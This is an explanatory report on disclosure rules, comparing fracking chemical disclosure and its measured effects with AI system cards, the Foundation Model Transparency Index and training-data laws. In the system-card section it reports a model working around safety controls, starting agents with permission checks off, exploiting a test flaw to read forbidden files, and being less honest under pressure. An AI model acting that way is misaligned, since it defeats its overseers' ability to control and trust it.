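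The California fracking jobs used 338 different additives, while routine work in the Southern California district used 525. A typical drilling job there used 54 chemicals, compared with 23 components in a typical fracking job statewide. Within the district, only 23 of 548 additives were used only in fracking. This comparison is weak because it included just 13 fracking jobs, and the overlap was smaller in statewide data. The study still gives some support to the Colorado groups that want companies to disclose drilling chemicals, since a rule limited to fracking can miss large amounts of similar substances.

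Withholding and poor identification affected both sources. On the voluntary FracFocus forms, 110 of the 338 additives had no CAS number. The share was higher in the mandatory reports, where 276 of the 525 additives used in routine work had none. These figures may exaggerate the problem because the researchers sometimes counted slightly different names for the same mixture separately. Still, mandatory reporting evidently didn't ensure that companies identified the additives they reported.

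### Who cleaned the data, and who could use it

SkyTruth, the EPA, the WellExplorer team and Open-FF all had to clean FracFocus data, and each repeated some of the others' work. Taxpayers, universities and independent projects paid for the corrections, while the companies that misspelled chemical names paid little or nothing. The EPA published its database and methods, which saved others some effort, but its data stopped in February 2013, and somebody has to keep cleaning the records as the registry grows.

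It is less clear how much residents, doctors and emergency crews benefited. WellExplorer lets residents enter a zip code or address and see the nearest wells, with the known effects of the ingredients used in them. Wetherbee and colleagues hoped people would use it to decide what to test their water for, but their paper introducing the tool gave no figures on how many residents used it.

Residents could also misread the results. WellExplorer has an option to show only "toxic wells", but it can identify a chemical as toxic only if the company gave a valid CAS number and the chemical is in one of WellExplorer's databases. The filtered results could therefore leave out a well with many secret ingredients, even though its neighbours may have more reason to test their water than people near a well with a complete form.

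Timing is a more basic problem for emergency crews, because companies usually had weeks after completing a well to file a form. Firefighters called to an accident during fracking would usually find no form for the well in the registry, and neither would a doctor treating someone exposed that day. The forms are more useful for investigating an illness or a contaminated well months later, if the relevant chemical isn't secret.

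A form may not help with a spill even if the company has already filed it. Before companies mix the fluid, they keep concentrated additives in separate containers, typically of 200 to 375 gallons. If one leaks, the fire crew needs to know what is in that product. The crew can find this on a traditional form if the company withheld nothing, but a form that uses the systems approach doesn't show which chemicals are in which product. That layout protects the supplier's recipe from competitors, but it means the crew would have to rely on the product's safety data sheet or call the supplier.

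## Whether disclosure changed what drilling companies did

Residents and fire crews may have had little direct use for FracFocus, but disclosure can change what companies do even if few people read the forms. A company might take more care with its wastewater if it expects a newspaper or an environmental group to check its disclosures. It might also stop paying for new fluid recipes if it expects rivals to read them there, as suppliers had warned. Economists have tested both predictions and found some support for each.

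### How to isolate the effect of a rule

Water quality changes for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison says little about a disclosure rule. Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that a rule affects with the change in similar places that it doesn't. The figures below are invented, in milligrams of salt per litre:

| Streams | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
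|---|---|---|---|
| Near fracked wells | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| No fracking nearby | 40 | 44 | +4 |

Without the rule, the streams near fracked wells would presumably also have gained 4 milligrams and reached 54. They ended at 48, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 6 milligrams, or about 11% less salt than expected. Someone who looked only at the first row would have estimated a reduction of 2.

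The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can observe. Researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before the rule. That helps, but it can't rule out another event that affected only one group at about the time the rule began.

### Less salt in the water near fracked wells

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, applied this method to 16 states whose disclosure rules took effect between August 2010 and March 2015. They combined the locations of 154,324 fracked wells with 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and other surface water from 2006 to 2019. They compared watersheds that had fracked wells before the rule with watersheds in the same state that never had any. In a stricter version, they compared only watersheds in the same sub-basin, a smaller area whose streams drain together.

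The researchers measured bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are abundant in the salty water that wells bring up from deep rock. The study's greatest strength is that its results don't depend on whether companies filled in forms honestly, because companies don't report these salts on FracFocus.

After the rules took effect, salt concentrations near fracked wells were 14% lower than expected in the statewide comparison and 9% lower in the stricter one. Bromide showed no clear change. Some comparison watersheds may have been downstream of fracking and so benefited too, which would hide part of the effect. When the researchers kept only comparison watersheds on higher ground, the estimated reduction was about 15 to 16%.

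Salt concentrations peak between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, roughly when a new well produces the most wastewater. That peak was 22% smaller after the rules took effect, which suggests that companies were handling wastewater more carefully. Companies also started about 7% fewer fracked wells, but the researchers attribute more than 90% of the improvement to less pollution from each well.

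The estimated 9 to 14% fall in salt concentrations is surprisingly large. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development*, found that new fracked wells raised salt concentrations only very slightly, to levels well below toxicity limits. Disclosure can't have removed more salt than fracking added. Many small increases in one watershed could add up to enough to explain the fall, but the earlier result is a reason to be cautious about its exact size.

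### What else could have cleaned the water

Eleven of the 16 rules took effect between August 2011 and January 2013. If fracking companies across the country got better at handling wastewater in those years for their own reasons, some of that improvement would appear in the study as an effect of disclosure. Comparing fracked watersheds with unfracked ones doesn't solve this problem, because only the fracked ones would have improved. The evidence from the smaller wastewater peak has the same weakness. In the study's favour, the two groups of watersheds showed no sign of diverging before the rules, and the decline began soon afterwards.

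Five states, including Pennsylvania and Ohio, also amended other rules when they introduced disclosure. Those two states supplied 48% of the water measurements, whereas Texas, with 42% of the wells, supplied only 3%. When Bonetti and colleagues controlled for rules on wastewater and drilling, their estimates barely changed. But their control was a count of rules, so a minor amendment counted as much as a ban on discharging wastewater.

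Another check used watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the disclosure rules didn't cover. If the rules caused the improvement, salt shouldn't have fallen there. The researchers estimated that it fell by about 4% in the statewide comparison and 5.5% in the stricter one, though neither change was statistically significant. The 5.5% estimate is more than half of the 9% fall they found near fracked wells, so this check doesn't rule out a general improvement in the industry.

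The evidence on spills is weaker than it first appears. Using records from Colorado, New Mexico, North Dakota and Pennsylvania up to 2015, the researchers report that spills and other incidents fell by 5 to 6% after the rules. But their model estimates the chance that a watershed had at least one incident in a given month, so the fall is about 6 percentage points. The average chance was only 8.1%, so the estimated effect is implausibly large.

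The estimate may be unreliable because all four states' rules took effect so close together, between 15 February and 16 April 2012. The model removes any change that the four states shared in a given month, so the result seems to depend almost entirely on how the states differed during those nine weeks.

Water near fracked wells probably became less salty after the rules, and it is fairly likely that disclosure contributed. How much of the 9 to 14% drop it caused is much less certain.

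### Public pressure

Disclosure rules didn't require companies to handle wastewater differently, but Bonetti and colleagues argue that the rules affected water quality through public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more articles on fracking's environmental effects, and local anti-fracking and watershed groups reported more volunteers. Protests also increased, though the evidence for that is weaker.

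Salt concentrations fell further where pressure was probably stronger. The percentages below are calculated from the study's stricter comparison:

| Feature of the area | Fall in salt with the feature | Fall in salt without it |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper before the rule | 17% | 9% |
| Local environmental group before the rule | 13% | 9% |
| Increase in coverage of fracking's effects | 20% | 6% |
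| Increase in volunteers | 30% | 9% |
| Above-median number of wells owned by publicly traded companies | 13% | 6% |
| Shorter deadline for filing forms | 14% | 2% |
| Stricter conditions for trade-secret claims | 12% | 6% |

The gaps are largest for increases in coverage and volunteers, but they are hard to interpret because those increases happened after the rules. A bad spill nearby could have led to more newspaper coverage and also made operators more careful. The presence of a newspaper or an environmental group doesn't have this problem, since the researchers recorded it before the rules. But those gaps are smaller, and chance could more easily explain them. Places with an active local press may also differ in other ways, such as how closely the state inspects wells.

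This account helps explain how incomplete forms could change what companies did. Even when a company withholds every ingredient, a watershed group can use the form to decide where to take samples, and a reporter can use it to find out who is working near a school. One alarming chemical may be enough for a story, and an operator can't easily predict which of its forms will attract attention.

The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, since the filing deadline made a clear difference and the gap for trade-secret conditions could easily be chance. Publishing the forms quickly may have mattered more than getting complete recipes. But the researchers measured strictness by counting the conditions in each state's law, and Konschnik and Dayalu had found that differences between those laws seemed not to affect how much companies withheld. So the states counted as strict may not have had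 more complete forms.

Bonetti and colleagues found a further fall of about 2.5% with each of three improvements to the FracFocus website, including the release of the full database. This is weak evidence that better data helped, because the website changed for every state at once. Any steady improvement in how companies worked would have produced the same pattern.

Disclosure can also affect people who never put pressure on a company. Chicago Booth's *When Fracking Chemicals Are Disclosed, Consumers Take Note* describes research in which the state laws led people to take "defensive measures," which may protect them even if the company changes nothing.

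### Fewer toxic chemicals, or fewer named ones

Salt comes mainly from the rock, so the water study can't show whether companies changed their fracking fluids. T. Robert Fetter examined that question in *Fracking, Toxics, and Disclosure* (2022) and, according to Bonetti and colleagues, found that operators used fewer hazardous chemicals once states required disclosure.

They found the same in their own analysis, which counted a chemical as hazardous if federal drinking-water or clean-water rules listed it as a contaminant or toxic pollutant, or if the EPA classed it as diesel. These chemicals' share of the fluid fell by 0.97 percentage points after the rules, about as much as the average share in the whole sample (0.96%). The median share was only 0.15%, so a few very high values probably strongly influenced the result.

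The more serious problem is that the data from both before and after the rules come from the companies' own forms. Before the rules, filing was voluntary, and Bonetti and colleagues reasonably assume that companies using more hazardous chemicals were less willing to file. If so, the rules brought in forms from the worst users, which should have raised the reported share and made a real reduction harder to detect.

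Withholding, by contrast, can lower the reported share of hazardous chemicals even when the fluid stays the same. For example, a company whose fluid is 1% hazardous chemicals might name all of them on a voluntary form, then label half of them "proprietary" once filing is compulsory. Without a name or CAS number, nobody can match those chemicals to a list of hazardous substances, so the reported share falls to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but companies did withhold a larger share of ingredient records in the later Harvard review than in the EPA's earlier data.

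There is also evidence that some companies withhold information for reasons unrelated to protecting an invention. Jiang (2024), in *Comply or Explain*, found that non-innovative companies withheld more chemicals where there was no water monitoring nearby. A lack of monitoring makes it safer to hide a toxic ingredient but doesn't make a recipe more valuable. An earlier version, *Mandatory Environmental Disclosure with Options to Withhold Trade Secrets*, compared sites run by the same operator, so differences between companies can't explain the pattern.

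Local politics also seems to matter. *Environmental Transparency and Value Appropriation from Innovation*, which covers more than 170,000 wells, found lower rates of trade-secret claims in congressional districts with more support for environmental regulation. This suggests that some of the claims didn't protect valuable recipes, since a company might keep local residents happy by giving up a secret that rivals couldn't profit from.

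The fall in toxic chemicals may still be real. Public pressure gives companies a reason to replace an alarming chemical or to hide it, and probably some companies replaced them while others hid them. To tell replacement from hiding, researchers would need complete ingredient lists from before and after the rules. Colorado now collects complete lists, which it used to issue its notices about banned chemicals, but it started more than a decade too late to show what companies used before the rules.

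### Copying better wells in Pennsylvania

Suppliers feared that competitors would read the forms. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they did. The study looked at Pennsylvania, where an unusual gap between two rules gave the researchers some information on recipes that rivals couldn't easily see.

From February 2011, operators had to report their chemicals to the state. The reports were public but very hard to access. Some took 18 months or more to appear in the state's subscription database. To see paper copies, a visitor had to book weeks ahead and could read about 25 documents a day. In April 2012, the state made operators file with FracFocus, where rivals could download the forms.

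The 2021 draft by Fetter and colleagues covers 4,862 wells. Research assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing in state reports, which supplied the chemicals for only 267 of the wells. For the others, the researchers used FracFocus and checked when each form became public. They could then tell which earlier recipes an operator could have seen when it fractured a new well.

They compared all 11.8 million possible pairs of wells and scored how similar each pair's fracking fluids were. Let A be the share of the first well's chemicals, by concentration, that also appear in the second well, and let B be the share of the second well's chemicals, also by concentration, that appear in the first. The similarity score is AB / (A + B − AB). It is 0 if the wells have no chemicals in common and 1 if each uses only chemicals found in the other. For example, if A is 0.8 and B is 0.6, the score is 0.48 /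 0.92, or about 0.52.

Different operators used more similar fluids when the earlier well's disclosure form was already public. This held after the researchers controlled for the date, the distance between the wells and the time between the two jobs, so the whole industry settling on the same recipe doesn't fully explain it.

Copying also seems to have increased gas production. Wells produced more gas if their fluid resembled the recent, public recipes of the most productive companies. In the draft's example, an otherwise average well drilled by the operator Hunt in the north-east of the state moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile of resemblance. Its predicted output over six months rises by 29%, from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot of well. Resemblance to good recipes that were not yet public had no clear effect.

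That last result is strange, because a good recipe should work just as well for a company that discovers it by accident. Fetter and colleagues suggest that a company copying from a public form can also see where the recipe worked, and so what kind of rock it suits, but the draft's test of this idea is unfinished. Alternatively, companies that studied the forms may have been improving in other ways at the same time. The evidence that companies copied recipes is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much gas the copying produced.

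Before disclosure, operators were probably already learning some of their rivals' recipes through shared fracturing contractors. Wells run by different operators had more similar fluids if the operators had hired the same contractor, and this link was about a fifth weaker when the earlier well's recipe was public.

### Fewer experiments

Copying may also discourage companies from developing new recipes. In this way, forced disclosure resembles a shorter patent. Fetter and colleagues cite a survey in which managers of petroleum research laboratories rated secrecy as effective for 57% of their process innovations and patents for 37%.

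To measure experimentation, the researchers compared each well's fluid with those of the 1,000 most recent wells. A computer program grouped similar fluids, and the researchers counted any well whose fluid fitted no group as an experiment. The share of wells counted as experiments fell from 6.6% before public disclosure to 3.8% afterwards. The most productive companies, whose experiments rivals copied most often, were among those that cut back.

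This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of recipes because it is a before-and-after difference in one state, with no comparison group. Gas prices don't seem to explain the fall, but companies may have needed fewer experiments as they learned how to fracture the Marcellus Shale.

The measure also has problems, because an unusual list of chemicals might be either an invention or a form with the wrong CAS numbers. FracFocus began warning companies about badly formatted numbers soon after Pennsylvania's rule took effect, so some of the "experiments" that disappeared may have been typing errors. A company could also have kept experimenting but listed its new ingredient as proprietary, which would make the experiment hard to recognise, just as withholding could hide the use of toxic chemicals.

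Other research on shale drilling suggests that the threat to innovation depends on timing. Steck, one of the economists behind the Pennsylvania study, estimated that the chance to learn from rivals was too small to affect investment once the industry had developed and companies faced less uncertainty. Under greater uncertainty, companies could invest much less because each preferred to wait for another to go first. In the theoretical model in Covert and Sweeney's *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment*, secrecy reduces this free riding, but companies make worse decisions because they can't learn from one another's results.

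Fetter and colleagues did not try to calculate whether Pennsylvania gained or lost overall. The gain from copying shows up in the output of existing wells, while the loss depends on what companies would have discovered from experiments they did not run. Steck's results suggest the loss is likely to be greatest while a technology is new, which is also when the public knows least about its risks. Steck found that public tests of the technology could help at that stage by encouraging investment and speeding up learning.

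## Model cards and system cards

Economists could study the effects of fracking disclosure because they had measurements of stream salinity that didn't come from the companies. There seems to be no similar research yet on whether documenting an AI model changes what its developer does. The evidence on AI documents mostly concerns what developers choose to put in them.

### From a short card to a 200-page report

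Mitchell and colleagues originally proposed the model card as a short document with nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. They gave two examples, one for a model that detected smiling faces in photographs and another for a model that detected toxic comments. They wanted developers to break down results by characteristics such as age or skin type, because a model that works well on average can still fail often for one group.

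System cards from the leading developers are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic reports tests of catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities.

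Some of the findings are unflattering. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low. It found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored internally, the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. A company writing purely for customers would presumably have left most of this out.

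OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same week, also discloses a weakness. It reports that Astra's monitorability, or how easily a monitor can detect bad behaviour, is worse than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate OpenAI overview describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Readers need both results, because a model that is harder to monitor might also draw fewer flags.

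The companies disclose much less about how they made their models. Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names its web crawler and gives a cutoff date of June 2026, but the section on training data doesn't name any datasets or give the total size of the data.

OpenAI describes its training data in terms that would fit nearly any large language model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5.2 was trained on "diverse datasets" that included public internet material, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 introduces the training data in almost the same words.

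Anthropic did not disclose the training data and methods, architecture, or number of parameters of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Parameters are the values that a model learns in training.

### Who decides what goes in

The developer decides almost everything about a system card, including which tests to run, which version of the model to test, and how much detail to report. Some results in Anthropic's September card are for Mythos 5.1, which shows what the model can do without the extra safeguards, and others are for Fable 5.1, which is closer to what most users get. Anthropic notes which version it tested for each result, so a careful reader can tell them apart.

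Developers usually publish the card when they release the model. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI promised to detail its safety testing in a card at launch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this practice mandatory. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new one, and a system card can serve as that report. The largest developers must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, but the other required information is fairly basic, such as the model's intended uses, and a card could meet all these requirements without naming any datasets.

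No regulator has to approve a card before the developer publishes it. Anthropic ran most of its September evaluations in-house. It also brought in outside testers, including the research organisation METR, whose findings supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. Outside testing of this kind is a useful check on particular conclusions, but not an audit of the whole card.

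Outside readers provide another check. Anthropic launched the next version of the model on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long review of the model's system card. In one heading, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about one of the risks from autonomous AI. Readers like Mowshowitz can challenge a developer's reasoning quickly and in public, but they usually can't find out whether the developer left out a test that went badly.

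Developers sometimes correct their own mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has a changelog, dated two days after the card came out, that shows corrections to small errors. Anthropic had put the wrong model name on several figures and misreported the setting at which the model did best on one test.

### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt for many uses. The index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and what happens afterwards.

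The Index's researchers invited 23 companies to submit reports answering every indicator, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond to their scores, and these responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average. A high score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the Index.

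| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
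| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

A company could earn a point either by disclosing a fact or by stating that it didn't have the information and naming the company that did. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, but Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for usage data after explaining that it lacked information from the businesses running its models. Rewarding this seems reasonable, since readers at least learn why the information is missing, but it means that IBM's score of 95 doesn't represent 95% of the facts a researcher might want.

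### How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration in transparency, but much of the fall came from scoring different companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged only 21.5, while the five companies that left after 2024 averaged a little over 60. These group averages, calculated from the published scores, suggest that the returning companies account for only about a third of the fall.

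Even that third is hard to interpret because the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from older ones. The researchers deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. In 2024, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other indicators became easier, such as those that now require a company to disclose only its five largest data sources.

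The researchers' sources also changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and a company's own report can include facts that nobody outside could find. Mistral's main model had also changed from one anyone could download to one only Mistral controlled.

Still, seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, and some had stopped disclosing specific facts, which changes to the scoring can't explain. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and the computing power it had used. It gave neither for its 2025 model. OpenAI had named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power but stopped naming a supplier. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

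Companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The group of companies contacted had changed somewhat, but two companies that wrote reports in 2024 declined to do so again. Transparency probably declined, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

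The scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores may not reflect what they disclose now.

### What companies leave blank

Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power behind their models and about how people used them:

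| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Size, content and accessibility of training data | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing power | 26% |
| Impact, including who uses the model | 29% |
| How the company obtained its training data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for products that use the model | 75% |

The last three topics mostly cover information that companies must give customers anyway, such as the terms of use. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for the first topic. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although journalists had widely reported that AI companies were buying such licences. Ten companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of training.

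Test results were more common, but outsiders often couldn't check or interpret them. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

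Anthropic and OpenAI both earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for model safeguards, but none for computing power or for the size, content and accessibility of their data. Their 2026 cards likewise have long sections on safety tests but little about training data.

IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model. It reported that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences between companies mostly reflect how much they choose to prioritise transparency. IBM's score is good evidence that a company can disclose this much and still sell its models.

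But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs mainly serve businesses, which may want to know about training data before they build on a model. Writer's model also cost only about $7 million to $8 million. The least open developers made the models thought to have used the most computing power. They may have more to lose by revealing their methods, so IBM's example doesn't show that full disclosure would do as little harm to OpenAI or Google.

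### Why companies hold back

Anthropic said for 27 of the 100 indicators that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that details about training data could help attackers "poison" the data by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. It also said there was no standard way to report environmental impacts.

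Google argued that competitors could work out more of its methods by combining the total computing power used for a model with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. Fracking suppliers had a similar fear of reverse engineering. The concern is plausible, since Pennsylvania's gas companies seem to have copied recipes from public forms. It is less clear how much a rival could learn from the computing total alone, which IBM and Writer both published for their own models.

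Security is a good reason to keep some details private, but it doesn't justify withholding a whole subject. Eight companies described how they guard against theft of their model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. They included Anthropic and Google, which both cited security as a reason to withhold other information. A general description of these protections probably gives a thief little help.

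Fear of lawsuits may be another reason, though Google didn't list it. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases discourage companies from naming their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing evidence of a model's risks could also help people who later sue over harm the model caused.

Public rankings put only limited pressure on these companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the list but gain little from being near the top. Among the companies that declined to take part, one said it was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that serve businesses, though the three highest scorers all mainly serve businesses.

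### No common form

FracFocus collected the same fields for every fracturing job and eventually released its data in bulk. System cards have no common set of fields and no bulk release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists the company's cards and updates as separate documents, and readers looking for GPT-6.1 Terra have to know that it is in an addendum to the Astra card. A researcher comparing one risk across every major model would have to find and read each developer's documents separately.

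One developer's cards can be fairly consistent. The numbered headings in Mowshowitz's review suggest that Anthropic kept the same main sections from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. But Wan and colleagues found that developers often describe capabilities, risks and safeguards differently. Even OpenAI's figures don't always match from one card to the next. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.6 card that results for older models came from recent versions of those models and might differ slightly from earlier published results.

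The Index team faced a smaller version of SkyTruth's problem with the FracFocus PDFs. People took weeks to find the information for six companies. The researchers also gave the job to an AI agent. It found more information than they had on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on an average of eight. It returned some irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its findings.

AI agents could therefore make long documents much easier to search, but they can't make results comparable if two developers ran different tests, or recover a number a developer never published.

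The Index also offers some evidence that a common template helps. In 2025, for the first time, the researchers gave companies an example answer for each indicator, and they credit the examples with making answers more consistent. IBM followed the examples' format almost throughout. But most of the invited companies ignored the template, which they could do without penalty.

### The EU's form and who gets to see it

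The European Union has a common form, the Model Documentation Form. It is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. The form covers the model's properties, distribution, intended uses, training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. The relevant legal duties took effect in August 2025, and penalties are due to begin a year later.

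Each entry on the form is meant for particular recipients. Businesses that build the model into their own products get the information they need to understand what it can do and where it may fail. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request further details, including the computing power and energy used in training. The developer has to keep the form up to date but only has to send regulators a copy if they ask.

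The public has no right to see the form, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of it. A company can therefore use the form to record facts that it leaves blank in the Transparency Index, and keep them from journalists, researchers and ordinary users.

Signing the Code is a poor guide to how open a company is in public. IBM, which scored 95, and Mistral, which scored 18, both signed it in full. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies, but Wan and colleagues don't think the Code caused the difference, because it came out midway through their work.

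Private reporting lets a regulator examine trade secrets that a company would refuse to publish, and it is less likely to help attackers or competitors. But outsiders can't correct errors in a form they never see, and they may not know whether a regulator has asked for it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosures "behind closed doors". The AI Act does, however, require developers to publish a summary of their training data.

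## Training-data disclosure in California and the European Union

California also requires a public summary, under Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws cover training data, the subject on which AI companies disclosed least in the Transparency Index. California gives developers a list of topics and lets them choose the wording, while the EU gives them a form to fill in.

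### What AB 2013 requires

The main disclosure duty, in California Civil Code section 3111, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about a system's training data on their websites before releasing or substantially modifying the system. It applies to systems released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law blog, lists the twelve topics it has to cover:

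- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and what types they are
- how the data serves the system's purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it
- whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
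- when the developer collected the data and when it first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military and national security systems available only to the federal government. It does not exempt small companies. It also has no exemption for trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. By contrast, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets.

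The legislature addressed concerns about secrecy by asking for less detail. According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset". Lawmakers replaced this with the high-level summary, partly because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. But they never defined "high-level summary" or provided a form. Crowell & Moring thought it unclear whether a company could comply by writing that it had trained its model on a large corpus of internet text and images.

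This vagueness makes it harder for the law to achieve its purpose. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the legislature's analysis of AB 2013 said the law should let consumers compare competing systems. Comparing them is difficult if each company decides how much to disclose.

AB 2013 also sets no penalty. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) expected the attorney general to enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not brought a case or explained how much detail a summary needs. The state's Justice Department asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

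### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems at once. Anthropic's summary is longer, and Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes and criticises much of it. The two companies gave similar answers on three of the most important topics:

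| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Public internet content, commercial providers, labelling services, users who opted in, data generated internally |
| Size | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Data "may include" material covered by others' rights |

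Neither company named any datasets. xAI, which develops the Grok models, also listed only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI.

Anthropic's answer on dataset size, "billions", is the oddest. Johnston estimates that this is too low by a factor of between 10,000 and a million, and notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Fifteen trillion is 15,000 billion, so a company with that much data could truthfully write "billions", but anyone reading the word in the ordinary way would imagine a far smaller dataset.

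Developers' answers on copyright give almost no information. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include protected material, and a developer that collects text from across the internet can be practically certain that they do. But companies have a reason to avoid saying so, because people suing over copyright could use what developers post, as Loring (2026) notes in *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

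OpenAI gave more definite dates, saying that it had been collecting data since about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for the collection period of its public data, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston also couldn't find in either document when Anthropic first used its datasets.

Johnston thinks Claude wrote Anthropic's summary. The AI-detection tool Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated, and the file's title still began with "[DRAFT]". Who wrote the text doesn't matter much if somebody checked it against the company's records. But Johnston also asked Claude to write a deliberately vague summary for an imaginary AI company, and some of the phrases it produced were nearly identical to Anthropic's. If someone with no knowledge of the data could have written much of the summary, readers can't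 learn much about the data from it.

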